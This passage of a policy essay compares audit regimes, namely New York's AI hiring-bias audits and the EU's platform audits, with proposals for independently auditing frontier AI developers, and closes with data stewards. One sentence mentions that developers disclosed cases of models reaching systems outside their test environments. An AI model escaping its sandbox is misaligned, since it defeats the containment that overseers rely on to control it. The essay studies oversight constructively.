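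In both places the company under audit chooses and pays the auditor, which gives auditors a reason to go easy on their clients. Some probably did, but much of what went wrong would also have kept an honest auditor from doing the job properly.

### What New York requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers software that scores, ranks or sorts people who apply for a job or promotion. An employer may not use such a tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results online and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

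The auditor compares how the tool treats people of different sexes and races. Suppose it advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The women's "impact ratio" is 40 percent divided by 50 percent, or 0.8. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. But the New York law sets no minimum, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.3 has complied and can keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply.

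The auditor must not have helped build, sell or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or the tool's vendor or have a financial interest in either. The rules require no qualification or accreditation.

The employer also decides whether the law applies to it. The city counts a tool only if the employer relies on nothing else, gives the tool's output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives a tool's score 40 percent of the weight, and the interview and CV 30 percent each, needs an audit. Another employer that also gives the same tool's score 40 percent, but gives the interview 40 percent and the CV 20 percent, can skip the audit.

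Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 auditors and other experts for *Auditing Work*. Those familiar with the city's rulemaking said that vendors and large employers had lobbied to narrow this definition. Civil society groups had warned that it would let employers exempt themselves. The lobbying resembles Stigler's account of capture, in which an industry shapes a rule before anyone enforces it.

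### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023 as a job seeker would, spending up to half an hour on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used a covered tool, and others may have sent notices by email or put the audit where the students did not look. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether there should have been one. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

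Several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. The fines help to explain why. They can reach $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, but an employer with a 1 percent chance of paying the full amount has an expected loss of only $5,475. Publishing a bad ratio, however, could give a rejected applicant's lawyer evidence for a much more expensive case.

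The published results look suspiciously good. Only 9 of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, but auditors told Groves and colleagues that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below that threshold. One employer had taken down a report that showed low ratios for two groups. An employer could hide a bad result this way without seeking a better one from another audit.

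Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) gathered all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024 for *Auditing the Audits*, and found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53 percent of them. This finding and the earlier one can both be right, because an audit contains many ratios. The reports in the earlier study averaged about 30 each, and if 9 in 386 ratios are low and they fall at random, about half of such reports will contain at least one. This comparison is rough, because low ratios probably cluster in the worst tools.

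### Audits without the data

Even a published audit may reveal little about a tool. In 83 percent of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues studied, some applicants' race or sex was unknown. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.9. If it also rejected 20 women who did not state their sex, the true ratio is 0.75. Gerchick and colleagues estimated that 70 percent of the ratios could fall below 0.8 if the missing applicants all belonged to the group in question. That is an extreme assumption, and the figure dropped to 28 percent when they assumed that the missing applicants resembled the others.

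The rules let an auditor use invented "test data" when there are too few real applicants, and 16 percent of the reports used it. In some of those reports, a random number generator produced the applicants' scores, and random scores will usually show little bias even if the real tool is biased.

Auditors often could not get better data. The law binds employers, but vendors usually hold the records, and some vendors used confidentiality agreements to withhold them from auditors. One auditor described a client that had no data on its applicants' sex and assumed half were women.

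Some problems look like capture. Groves and colleagues found auditors who also sold advice to the employers they audited, and employers who counted another of their own departments as an independent auditor. Gerchick and colleagues found one auditor that gave tools a pass or fail, sometimes without demographic data for most applicants, and they never found a published fail. The auditor may pass every tool, or employers whose tools failed may not have published the result. Nobody has repeated these auditors' calculations on the original data, the way the engineering colleges repeated readings in Gujarat, so the effect of the conflicts of interest is unknown.

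### A regulator that waited for complaints

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law, Local Law 144, from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75 percent of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's helpline never reached the department responsible. One caller was told to complain to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

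The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, some concerning the auditors' independence. All 32 were on researchers' lists of companies that had posted an audit, so this review could not have caught an employer that failed to post a required audit.

The department accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full, including closer reviews of audits. It declined to create a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about, citing limited resources and saying it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. But a department that relies on complaints, and rarely receives them, would see little evidence of non-compliance even if it were widespread. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI, a firm that sells these audits and would gain from stricter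 enforcement, but the law firm DLA Piper describes the main findings in the same way.

The New York City Council has since ordered a study of how such tools affect employees (*Local Law 25 of 2026*, 2026). Illinois has gone further and, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions since January 2026.

Null compliance would be less of a problem for released frontier models, because only a few companies build them and people would notice if one came out without a required audit. Outsiders know much less about the models that developers use only internally, and a law that let developers decide which of those models it covered could fail as New York's did. Audits of frontier AI would also require harder measurements than the impact ratio, which is simple arithmetic. By the city's definition an impact ratio cannot exceed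 1, yet 54 percent of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues studied contained one that did.

### The EU's platform audits

The EU's Digital Services Act sets rules for how online platforms handle illegal content, explain their moderation decisions and disclose advertising. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess and reduce the risks they pose to society, such as harm to public health or civic debate. Each year they must hire an auditor to check that they comply, and publish the auditor's report.

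The European Commission names the services that must publish audit reports, so a missing report is easy to notice. All 19 services due to publish in 2024 did so. By December 2025, two services named later, the shopping site Temu and the pornography site XNXX, had not published theirs.

Three of the largest accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the first 19 audits under the Digital Services Act, according to Albert's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement* (2025). The auditors were surprisingly critical of the companies that paid them. Compact's *From regulation to reality* counted negative overall opinions for 18 of the 19 services. In the second year, auditors gave 19 of 23 services a negative opinion and only the pornography site Stripchat a fully positive one, according to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026).

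Each audit covers dozens of separate duties, though, and the platforms passed most of them:

| Auditors' opinions on individual duties | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

Negative opinions may have fallen because platforms are complying better, because auditors have become more lenient, or both. The percentages leave out duties on which auditors gave no opinion, and the second year included four new platforms. KPMG audits some of these platforms, so it has an interest in presenting the system as a success.

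Auditors do not seem to lose clients for issuing negative opinions. Of the 19 services that have published two reports, only X and the shopping site AliExpress changed auditors. Wikipedia kept its auditor and went from no negative opinions to the highest share of them. A negative opinion also harms a platform much less than a junk rating harms a bond issuer, since the platform can publish its reasons for not following the auditor's advice. These milder consequences may make it easier for auditors to be strict.

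### Strict on deadlines, generous on risk

Auditors were toughest where the law is specific. Platforms must promptly tell people who report illegal content what they decided and how to challenge the decision, and 43 percent of the 2025 reports gave a negative opinion on this duty. The duties to assess and reduce risks to society are much vaguer, and in the first year X was the only service to get a negative opinion on them.

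In *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, Holznagel (2025) found that the auditors mostly checked whether a platform had a procedure for assessing risks, not whether its conclusions were right. EY had agreed with Meta, which owns Facebook, not to give opinions on how to interpret the law, and Meta defined the ambiguous terms itself. Facebook treats someone as "frequently" posting illegal content after seven violations in a year, and then blocks the account in the relevant country for 24 hours. Holznagel found this surprisingly lenient, but the public knows about it only because of the audit.

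The law's vagueness explains part of this, since nobody had settled what a good risk assessment looks like. But an auditor who lets the client define the terms is checking whether the client follows its own rules. Carbon offset certifiers had the same problem with the registry's formula, but here the company under audit wrote the definitions.

EY also stated that it gave no assurance on "the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems" at YouTube, and KPMG and Deloitte included similar statements in other reports. This matters for frontier AI because the EU AI Act also asks developers of the most capable models to deal with "systemic risk", another vague term. The platform audits are a closer parallel than New York's because a few very large companies hire large audit firms to judge vaguely defined duties. However, they are poor evidence of how well such firms could test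 a model's dangerous abilities, because they mostly avoided judging algorithms.

### No opinion during an investigation

In the first year, EY gave no conclusion on 14 of Facebook's duties because the Commission was investigating them and might have evidence that EY had not seen. In the second year, Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion, for the same reason. An industry group that includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG had advised auditors to take this approach in many cases.

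Holznagel argues that the law does not exempt duties under investigation from audit, and that a second opinion would be most useful on those duties. Albert suspects that auditors fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them. That fear would be rational, and giving no opinion is at least better than giving a false pass, but a platform's most doubtful conduct can then go unaudited for years. The rules call for a clear opinion, according to EU Reporter's *Commission adopts rules on independent audits under the Digital Services Act*, yet by December 2025 the Commission had not formally objected to the missing opinions.

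### X replaces its auditor

X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, gave conclusions even on the duties under investigation. It found that X had not properly assessed how its recommendation system, moderation and advertising contributed to risks. X claimed to have a separate assessment of the risks from its use of data, but never produced it.

X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties, saying that the Commission might disagree with them. It then hired BDO, which belongs to the same industry group as the three big firms. BDO followed the group's advice and gave no conclusion on duties under investigation. According to KPMG's count, X then received no negative opinion on any individual duty, and the overall opinion was negative only because so many investigations were open.

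X's switch is the clearest sign of auditor shopping in either system, though X may have had other reasons for it, and FTI's findings may have been harsh partly because X complied less than other platforms. The group's advice was public, so X could predict what a member firm would do without asking it for a draft.

Readers can at least compare the two reports, because the law required X to publish both. The Commission could settle which auditor was closer to the truth, but its investigation into X's risk duties was still open in December 2025, two years after it began. The Commission fined X €120 million that month, but for breaking transparency rules.

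## Proposed AI auditors and who would hire, pay and approve them

The EU's platform audits are required by a law that names the companies it covers and makes them publish the results. Frontier AI developers have begun to promise outside audits without such a law. A plan for auditing them has to settle who hires the auditor, who pays, who decides what the auditor examines, who approves the auditor as competent and independent, and who sees the report.

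### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed a two-page agreement with President Trump called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that, under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should monitor their models' capabilities and behavior, and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An independent external auditor or evaluator should then assess the controls. An independent committee of the board should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes the problems.

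The accord creates no legal duties. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called it "morally binding" and that the White House announced no way to enforce it. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set AI safety standards, and left open whether governments should eventually turn the measures into law.

On 3 December the administration's AI task force agreed deadlines with the six companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists these deadlines. By 31 December each company should have an internal safety team, an external auditor and a public timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. According to the White House statement in The Jerusalem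 Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies only "will aim" to have the board committee meet by the end of January.

These dates let managers choose the auditor before the independent directors have met, and sign the contract before the company has written the standards the auditor will apply. A careful company could consult its directors early and leave the contract open, but one that wanted an easy audit could agree a narrow scope in December and write lenient standards in January.

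The accord therefore leaves most of the decisions to the developer. The developer hires the auditor and presumably pays it, since the accord provides no other money. Nobody has to approve the auditor. The reports go to the board committee, and none of the published commitments requires the developer to show them to anyone else.

Desai (2026) argues in *Schellman CEO* that two developers could both keep the promise with audits of very different quality. Suppose a developer has ten safety controls, and its contract lets the auditor test only the four that the developer trusts most. The auditor can truthfully report that every control it tested worked, and customers may assume that all ten do. Desai also warns about auditors reviewing controls they helped design. Desai's company, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from rules that favour accredited firms, but the gap in the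 promise is real.

The accord could still improve on what came before. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues found that Meta and xAI had worked with outside assessors less consistently than OpenAI and Anthropic had, so any serious auditor might be an improvement for those two. Outsiders will also be able to see fairly easily whether the companies hire an auditor as promised, because there are only six and the deadline is public. In New York, by contrast, outsiders could not tell which employers owed an audit.

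### What American law adds

Congress is unlikely to fill the gaps soon. Duball reports that Trump still opposes federal legislation and that Congress is at an impasse. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technological change had "rendered obsolete" the solutions in an earlier House report on AI.

California has come closest to requiring audits. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers of the largest models hire an outside auditor every year, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In 2025 he signed a narrower law, SB 53, which makes large developers publish how they use outside assessors but doesn't require an audit.

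Another Californian bill, SB 813, introduced by Senator Jerry McNerney in 2025, would have had the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary, but a certified developer would have gained a defence against some lawsuits over harm its model caused. The bill did not become law that year.

A legal defence gives developers a strong reason to volunteer, but it can also make a certificate valuable for reasons unrelated to safety, as regulation did for credit ratings. Suppose a developer expects to lose $100 million a year in lawsuits, and a certificate would halve those losses. The certificate is worth $50 million a year, whichever approved certifier issues it. If a strict certifier demands $30 million of safety work and a lenient one demands $5 million, the developer does better with the lenient one unless the extra work saves it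 at least $25 million. Only the attorney general could change this, by identifying lenient certifiers and withdrawing their approval.

Government can also review models itself. In August 2026 the White House and the large developers agreed on a voluntary framework that lets federal officials review frontier models, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). A government reviewer does not need the developers' money. But the administration does not plan to publish the framework, so outsiders cannot tell what the officials examine or which models they leave out.

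Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued after the accord that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the harm. Liability could make developers want honest audits, because they would pay for the faults that an auditor missed. But it could also make them afraid of a written record of faults. Employers in New York had the same reason to keep low impact ratios off their websites.

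### Europe's certifiers and its code of practice

The EU's AI Act is binding, but its strictest form of outside review does not apply to frontier models. For some products the Act relies on notified bodies, which are private certifiers that national governments approve. TÜV Rheinland was a notified body when it certified PIP's breast implants. A company that builds AI into a higher-risk medical device chooses a notified body and pays it for a certificate. Developers of most other high-risk systems, including hiring software, assess their own systems. Many of these duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, some until as late as August 2028.

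The notified body system has useful safeguards against firms shopping around for a lenient assessor. An applicant must declare that it has not made the same application to another notified body, and a body that refuses a certificate must tell the other notified bodies.

Different rules cover general-purpose models. Their developers have had duties under the Act since August 2025, and can follow a code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025 to show that they comply. By January 2026 many developers had signed the code, but Meta and the Chinese companies had not.

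The code commits signatories to having independent outside evaluators test the models that pose the most serious risks, with two exceptions. A developer can skip the evaluators if the model is similar to one it has already shown to be safe, or if the developer searches early and cannot find anyone qualified. The code's example of such a search is a public call for evaluators that stays open for 20 business days.

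The second exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but the developer influences how scarce they are. If it offers ten days of access, a low fee and a strict confidentiality agreement, good evaluators may not apply, and it can then truthfully report that it found nobody. To test this claim, a regulator would need to see the terms of the offer as well as the number of replies.

*Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the chapter on serious risks, also ties the depth of assessment and the detail of reporting to the size of the risk. This saves effort on safe models. But the developer makes the first estimate of the risk, and if that estimate is too low, the model gets less of the scrutiny that might correct it.

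The code is better than the accord on who sees the results. A signatory sends the Commission's AI Office a report on the model, including any available reports from outside evaluators. The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026, so at least one reader of these reports has some power to act on them.

### Assurance levels and an auditor of auditors

Brundage and colleagues have proposed the most detailed plan. They want auditors to examine the whole company as well as its models, because much of the risk comes from how a company secures its systems, uses unreleased models internally and decides what to release. An audit would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by models, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI.

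Brundage and colleagues also propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which rank audits by how much confidence they can support. At AAL-1, which they equate with the best current practice, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public information, takes less on trust and looks at the company more broadly. At AAL-4, the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Nobody can yet audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

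The levels give readers more information than a simple seal of approval. A company that passed an AAL-1 audit and one that passed an AAL-2 audit could both advertise that they had passed, but a reader who knew the levels would see the difference. METR's work inside Anthropic in October 2026 seems closer to AAL-2 than AAL-1, because the team had access like an employee's and studied the company's research as a whole.

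An audit would also go out of date as the model changed. If a developer replaced a model two months after the audit report appeared, an annual certificate would describe the old model for its remaining ten months. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to list the model version and safeguards it depends on, and to lapse when these change significantly. They would review slow-changing matters such as governance once or twice a year, inspect after a major release or incident, and monitor the fastest-changing systems automatically. There is no agreement on how large a change in a model should trigger a new review.

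The plan gives the auditor more control over scope than the accord does. The auditor would start from common criteria but could choose its own tests and widen the inquiry if something looked wrong. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, similarly distinguishes between outside assessors checking whether a developer's tests support its conclusions and testing the model with different methods. Checking the developer's tests is cheaper, but it will tend to miss a danger that the developer never thought to test for.

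If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor would draw an adverse conclusion, as accountants can when a client withholds records. This would discourage secrecy. METR's pilot instead let companies leave silently.

The company would have a chance to correct factual errors in a draft. The auditor would record the company's objections and, where appropriate, include them in the final report. Directors, executives and in some cases regulators would get the full report, while the public would get a summary or a redacted version. The PCAOB keeps the equivalent exchanges with audit firms secret.

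Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" with government-approved standards and the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They also ask auditors to document their methods well enough for others to repeat the work. Repeating it should be easier for AI than for carbon offsets, since a second team can run the same test on the same model. But small differences in the model version or in how testers access the model can change the results, so the second team would need the exact version.

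One proposal is for AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund early studies of audit quality. Donations from AI companies would create a milder version of the problem of companies paying their own auditors, because the researchers judging the audits would depend partly on money from the companies being audited. A compulsory fee, such as the one that funds the PCAOB, would be safer but would require a law.

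### Licensed private regulators

Brundage and colleagues would have the overseer watch how auditors work. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposes that the government focus on results instead. The government would set the outcomes it wanted, such as a maximum rate of some kind of accident, and license private regulators that could achieve them. The law would require each AI company to choose and pay a licensed regulator, which would write detailed rules and check that the company followed them. The government would measure the results and withdraw the licence of any regulator that fell short.

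Competition has a better purpose here than in credit rating. A private regulator could win clients by finding a cheaper way to reach the required outcome, but it would lose its licence if it won them by tolerating accidents. Companies would pay the regulators and the law would guarantee demand for their services, but the government would still have a check that depended on neither.

This works only if the government can measure the outcome in time. Suppose a strict regulator's clients each have a 0.1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, and a lenient regulator's clients each have a 1 percent chance. If each regulator has three clients, the lenient one has an 86 percent chance of going five years without a catastrophe. It would then look as good as the strict one, and it would probably have cost its clients less.

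Governments could count smaller incidents instead. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have all disclosed cases in which models reached systems outside their test environments, and such cases are common enough to compare. But the companies report most of these incidents themselves. A regulator that AI companies choose and pay has little reason to press them to report more, since each report would count against the regulator's licence. The government would need its own way of finding incidents, which would require some of the technical skill that the scheme was supposed to make unnecessary.

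### Who hires on the client's side

Langenbucher proposes accrediting AI gatekeepers and creating a committee on the client's side, like the independent directors who hire a listed company's auditor in the United States. Managers would then have less power to threaten the people reviewing their work with dismissal.

The accord includes a board committee but does not explicitly let it choose the auditor. Giving it that power would cost almost nothing and need no legislation. This would help most against pressure from managers, such as Enron's managers put on Andersen, and less where directors and managers want the same thing. Shareholders elect even the independent directors, and at Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes. Every director also has some reason to prefer a report that does not frighten investors, so a committee cannot replace someone outside the company who reads the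 auditor's report.

The main schemes answer the questions about hiring, payment, scope, approval and reporting as follows:

| Scheme | Who hires | Who pays | Who sets the scope | Who approves the auditor | Who sees the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Developer | Presumably the developer | Largely the developer | Nobody | Board committee |
| EU code of practice | Developer | Not specified | The code, in proportion to estimated risk | No outside body | EU AI Office |
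| EU notified bodies | Developer | Developer | The AI Act | National government | Developer, with refusals going to other notified bodies |
| Brundage and colleagues | Not settled | Not settled, but preferably not the developer | Common criteria, which the auditor can go beyond | Accreditation programme and auditor of auditors | Directors and executives in full, the public in summary |
| Hadfield and Clark | Developer, from a licensed list | Developer | Private regulator, to meet government targets | Government | Private regulator and government |

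### Finding another payer

Brundage and colleagues would forbid payment that depends on an audit's result, but they accept that an auditor could still hope to be rehired. They wanted progress towards other payment models by the end of 2026. The six signatories of the accord are due to hire their own auditors by the same date.

In the meantime an auditor could limit how much of its income comes from one client. Other professions often consider a firm's independence threatened when one client provides 10 or 15 percent of its fees. Frontier AI has too few developers for this to work easily. A specialist that audited all six signatories for equal fees would get almost 17 percent of its income from each. To stay under 10 percent, an auditor that charged one developer $4 million would need more than $40 million in total fees. A 10 percent limit would therefore favour large accounting and consulting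 firms, which may have other business with the developer, as Accenture does with Anthropic. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit.

Brundage and colleagues list several possible payers without choosing one, because there is little evidence beyond a few studies such as the Gujarat experiment. Insurers appeal for the same reason they did in the early days of Underwriters' Laboratories, but some have asked regulators to let them exclude AI risks from their policies. Brundage and colleagues want governments to answer these requests quickly, and to buy only from frontier developers whose insurance explicitly covers AI.

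Business customers could also pay for audits, especially in medicine or finance. A bank would want to know whether a model leaks its data or makes costly mistakes, but it has much less reason to pay for a test of whether the model could help a stranger make a weapon. Customer funding would therefore work better for tests of product failures than for tests of the dangers that lead people to call for frontier audits.

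A levy on the whole industry would cover both. If developers had combined revenue of $100 billion, a levy of 0.2 percent would raise $200 million, enough for 500 auditors at $400,000 each. That might more than double the number of people who now test frontier models for safety. A regulator or another independent body would have to hold the money and assign the auditors, because developers who controlled the fund could still choose their auditors as a group.

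The six signatories, who already meet to discuss standards, could try a small version without waiting for Congress. They could pay fixed fees into a common fund and let an outside body assign each of them an auditor. A voluntary fund would last only as long as the companies wanted it to, but it would remove the link between a company's payment and the verdict on that company.

### Auditors who want rules for auditors

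Much of the pressure for stricter rules comes from people who sell audits. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts of interest and independent checks on quality. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by Patrick Sullivan of the audit firm A-LIGN, similarly argues that a credible market protects careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones.

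Superficial auditors can undercut careful ones on price. If a thorough audit costs $3 million and a superficial one costs $500,000, and both satisfy the accord, a developer will choose the thorough audit only if it thinks the extra rigor is worth $2.5 million. Gujarat's pollution auditors were under similar pressure.

But established firms also benefit when rules keep out newcomers, as Stigler would have expected, and whoever writes the rules decides which firms earn the rent. Requiring years of experience in financial auditing would exclude METR, while requiring staff who have trained frontier models would exclude most accounting firms and favour recent employees of the companies under review.

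Some of the 48 people who wrote the paper by Brundage and colleagues have an interest in its proposals. They work for UL Solutions, METR, Apollo Research and the AI Underwriting Company, all of which could supply audits or related services. Others work at universities and policy institutes, and according to the paper not every author endorses every claim. The paper proposes that the "AI evaluation ecosystem" set up the accreditation programme. If this meant that evaluators approved one another, it would resemble the peer review in which Deloitte gave Andersen a clean report. The separate auditor of auditors, with government approval of its standards, is a better safeguard.

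Firms are already selling products that may shape the eventual rules. According to Desai, the American accountants' professional body, the AICPA, and the AI Underwriting Company recently began offering a joint service that combines SOC 2, an established examination of how a company protects data, with technical tests of AI agents. The testers repeat these tests every quarter, which is an improvement on a yearly certificate. But the tests concern agents, so a pass would reveal little about how a developer controls an unreleased model internally.

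### Few experts and imperfect audits

Defenders of modest schemes often point out that hardly anyone can do the work. Brundage and colleagues agree that audit organisations could not meet demand if every frontier developer asked for the highest assurance levels. They think broad coverage at the lower levels is probably achievable with help from security testers, law firms, accountants and academics. A lead auditor could be responsible for the whole audit and hire specialists for particular subjects, such as biological weapons.

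The shortage also weakens the rules on independence. Many frontier AI experts own shares in the companies they would audit, and employees of private companies may find theirs hard to sell. Brundage and colleagues would therefore bar only lead auditors from owning shares directly, and make everyone else disclose theirs. People who had recently left a developer could work as subcontractors on narrow technical tasks. An expert with a conflict of interest might then do the real work under a lead auditor's name. Making lead auditors sign the findings is a partial remedy, and has improved results in financial auditing.

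Governments have a similar shortage of expertise. Trump defended self-policing partly by saying that it is hard for outsiders to get into such complex models. Private auditors could build expertise faster than a ministry, and the FAA relied on Boeing's engineers for much the same reason. However, the British government has staffed its AI Security Institute, so a government can recruit experts when it decides to pay for them. Even a scheme that relied on private auditors would need some public experts to notice what those auditors missed.

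An imperfect audit can be better than none. Suppose 20 of every 100 safety claims by developers are false, and an audit catches 10 of those 20. Of the 90 claims that pass, 10 are false, so a reader who trusts a passed claim is wrong about 11 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent without the audit.

The audit could make the public less safe if it replaces a regulator's own inspections. If those inspections would have caught 12 of the 20 false claims, 8 would have got through. If the regulator stops inspecting because the auditors have approved the claims, 10 get through. The audit would help if the regulator kept inspecting, particularly if inspectors and auditors made different mistakes.

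A weak audit is therefore least harmful when readers know how weak it is, so there is a good argument for printing the assurance level and the excluded topics on the front of every report. Companies will want to advertise that they were "audited" without the qualifications, as sellers of carbon credits did, so the rules for auditors would also have to cover what their clients can claim in public.

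## Data stewards and the value of pooled data

Unlike an auditor, a data steward would bargain with the AI developer on behalf of the people whose writing, music, medical records or browsing habits the developer wants. Stewards could fail their members in the same ways as collecting societies. But unlike successful songwriters, members would have very little to threaten a bad steward with, because one person's data is often worth almost nothing by itself.

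### Who would control the data

In 2018 the computer scientist Jaron Lanier and the economist Glen Weyl proposed organisations they called mediators of individual data. A mediator would negotiate payment for its members' data, much as a union negotiates wages. It would owe them a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to put their interests before its own. Lanier and Weyl wanted each mediator to be large enough to bargain with a technology company, but they also wanted mediators to compete for members.

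A year later the legal scholar Sylvie Delacroix and the computer scientist Neil Lawrence proposed data trusts. A trustee manages something for other people, and under English law a court can remove a trustee who abuses the position. Delacroix and Lawrence expected many trusts with different terms, so that someone who wanted to help medical research could choose a different trust from someone who cared more about privacy. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, compares this design with data cooperatives, which belong to their members as a credit union does. Members have to do less in a trust than in a cooperative, but they depend more on the trustee.

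Henderson and Prewitt (2023), in *Data Coalitions & Escrow Agents*, propose data coalitions that would owe their members a fiduciary duty and also answer to them democratically. People could join several coalitions, each looking after a different part of their data, and developers would have to go through the coalitions to get the best recent data. Henderson and Prewitt concede that coalitions have struggled to gain momentum without a law to support them.

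Most of these plans began with personal data. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, apply the idea to journalists, researchers and artists whose work goes into AI models. Copying information costs almost nothing, so competition pushes its price towards zero, and the companies that can gather and process the most information keep most of its value. Vincent and colleagues want the people who produce the information to bargain together over pay, how developers may use the data and what developers must report. They also ask competition authorities to make clear that such groups are not illegal cartels.

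Vincent and colleagues hope for a market with "multiple sites of durable market power". This applies Galbraith's idea of countervailing power to AI, with the same risk that the organisation will keep its gains for itself.

### Why a steward can keep most of the money

*The Economics of Social Data* (Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan, 2020) shows how easily this can happen. In its model, a single intermediary pays shoppers for data about how much they would spend on a product, then sells what it learns to the seller, who uses it to set prices.

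A shopper might refuse to share her data if she expects the seller to use it to charge her more. But if everyone else has agreed to share theirs, the seller can already predict a lot about her from people like her, so refusing would hardly change the price she faces. The intermediary can therefore win her agreement with a very small payment, because it has to compensate her only for the extra harm her own data does, and nobody compensates her for what other people's data reveals about her.

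As the number of shoppers grows, the payment to each falls towards zero. The total paid to them never exceeds a fixed limit, while the intermediary's profit grows in proportion to their number.

A simpler example shows the same effect. Suppose the data of *n* people is worth 100*n*/(*n* + 1) dollars to a developer. One person's data is worth $50, ten people's $90.91 and 100 people's $99.01. The hundredth person adds only about one cent, because 99 people's data is already worth $99. If the steward pays each of the 100 members that cent, it pays out about $1 and keeps $98, or 99 percent. If it divided the money equally, each member would get 99 cents.

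This leaves out much of the original model, in which the intermediary's income does not level off and the payments compensate shoppers for higher prices instead of sharing out a gain. Bergemann and colleagues also assume that shoppers expect one another to agree. If the intermediary had to sign them up one at a time, it would have to pay the early ones more, but its total payments would still grow much more slowly than its income.

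The result also depends on pooling the data anonymously. If the intermediary tells the seller who each shopper is, the seller can set personal prices, so each person's data keeps some value and payments do not fall to zero. Anonymous data is cheaper to buy, which gives the intermediary a reason to protect privacy. In the basic version of the model, anonymous data is always more profitable for the intermediary. Shoppers are better off with anonymity than with personal prices, although anonymity also lowers what they are paid for their data.

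Members also do no worse with a greedy steward than by dealing with the developer directly, because the developer could offer each of them only one cent. The steward can bargain for more because it can refuse on behalf of everyone, which puts the whole $99 at stake. Its rules determine what it does with the money.

Competition between stewards would not solve this. Suppose two stewards have 50 members each. Either one's data is worth $98.04 alone, and both together are worth $99.01. Because the second steward's data adds only 97 cents, the developer can play the two off against each other until neither can charge much more than that. Competition makes a retail chain pass on its savings, but here it would drive down the price that members hoped to share. A single steward could charge nearly $99, but it would face no pressure to pass the money on to its members.

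### What data deals have paid so far

Most organisations that already sell data to AI developers are publishers and online platforms that collected it for other reasons. Jia, Oala and colleagues (2026) gathered 73 publicly known deals in *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators*. Only six mentioned sharing revenue with the people who created the material, and only one of those came with a figure, $2,500. The other deals with published amounts totalled $677.3 million.

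For 57 of the 73 deals, no amount was public. The lack of a reported payment to creators also does not prove that they got nothing. Some authors have contracts that entitle them to a share, and the journalists at News Corp, which signed a deal worth about $250 million over five years, earn salaries. The volunteers who write on Reddit have no such contracts or salaries. Reddit had signed data licences worth $203 million by early 2024 and passed none of the money on to them.

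Jia and colleagues also found that OpenAI was the buyer in 24 of the deals. A steward paid a share of OpenAI's revenue would gain if OpenAI pushed smaller rivals out of the market.

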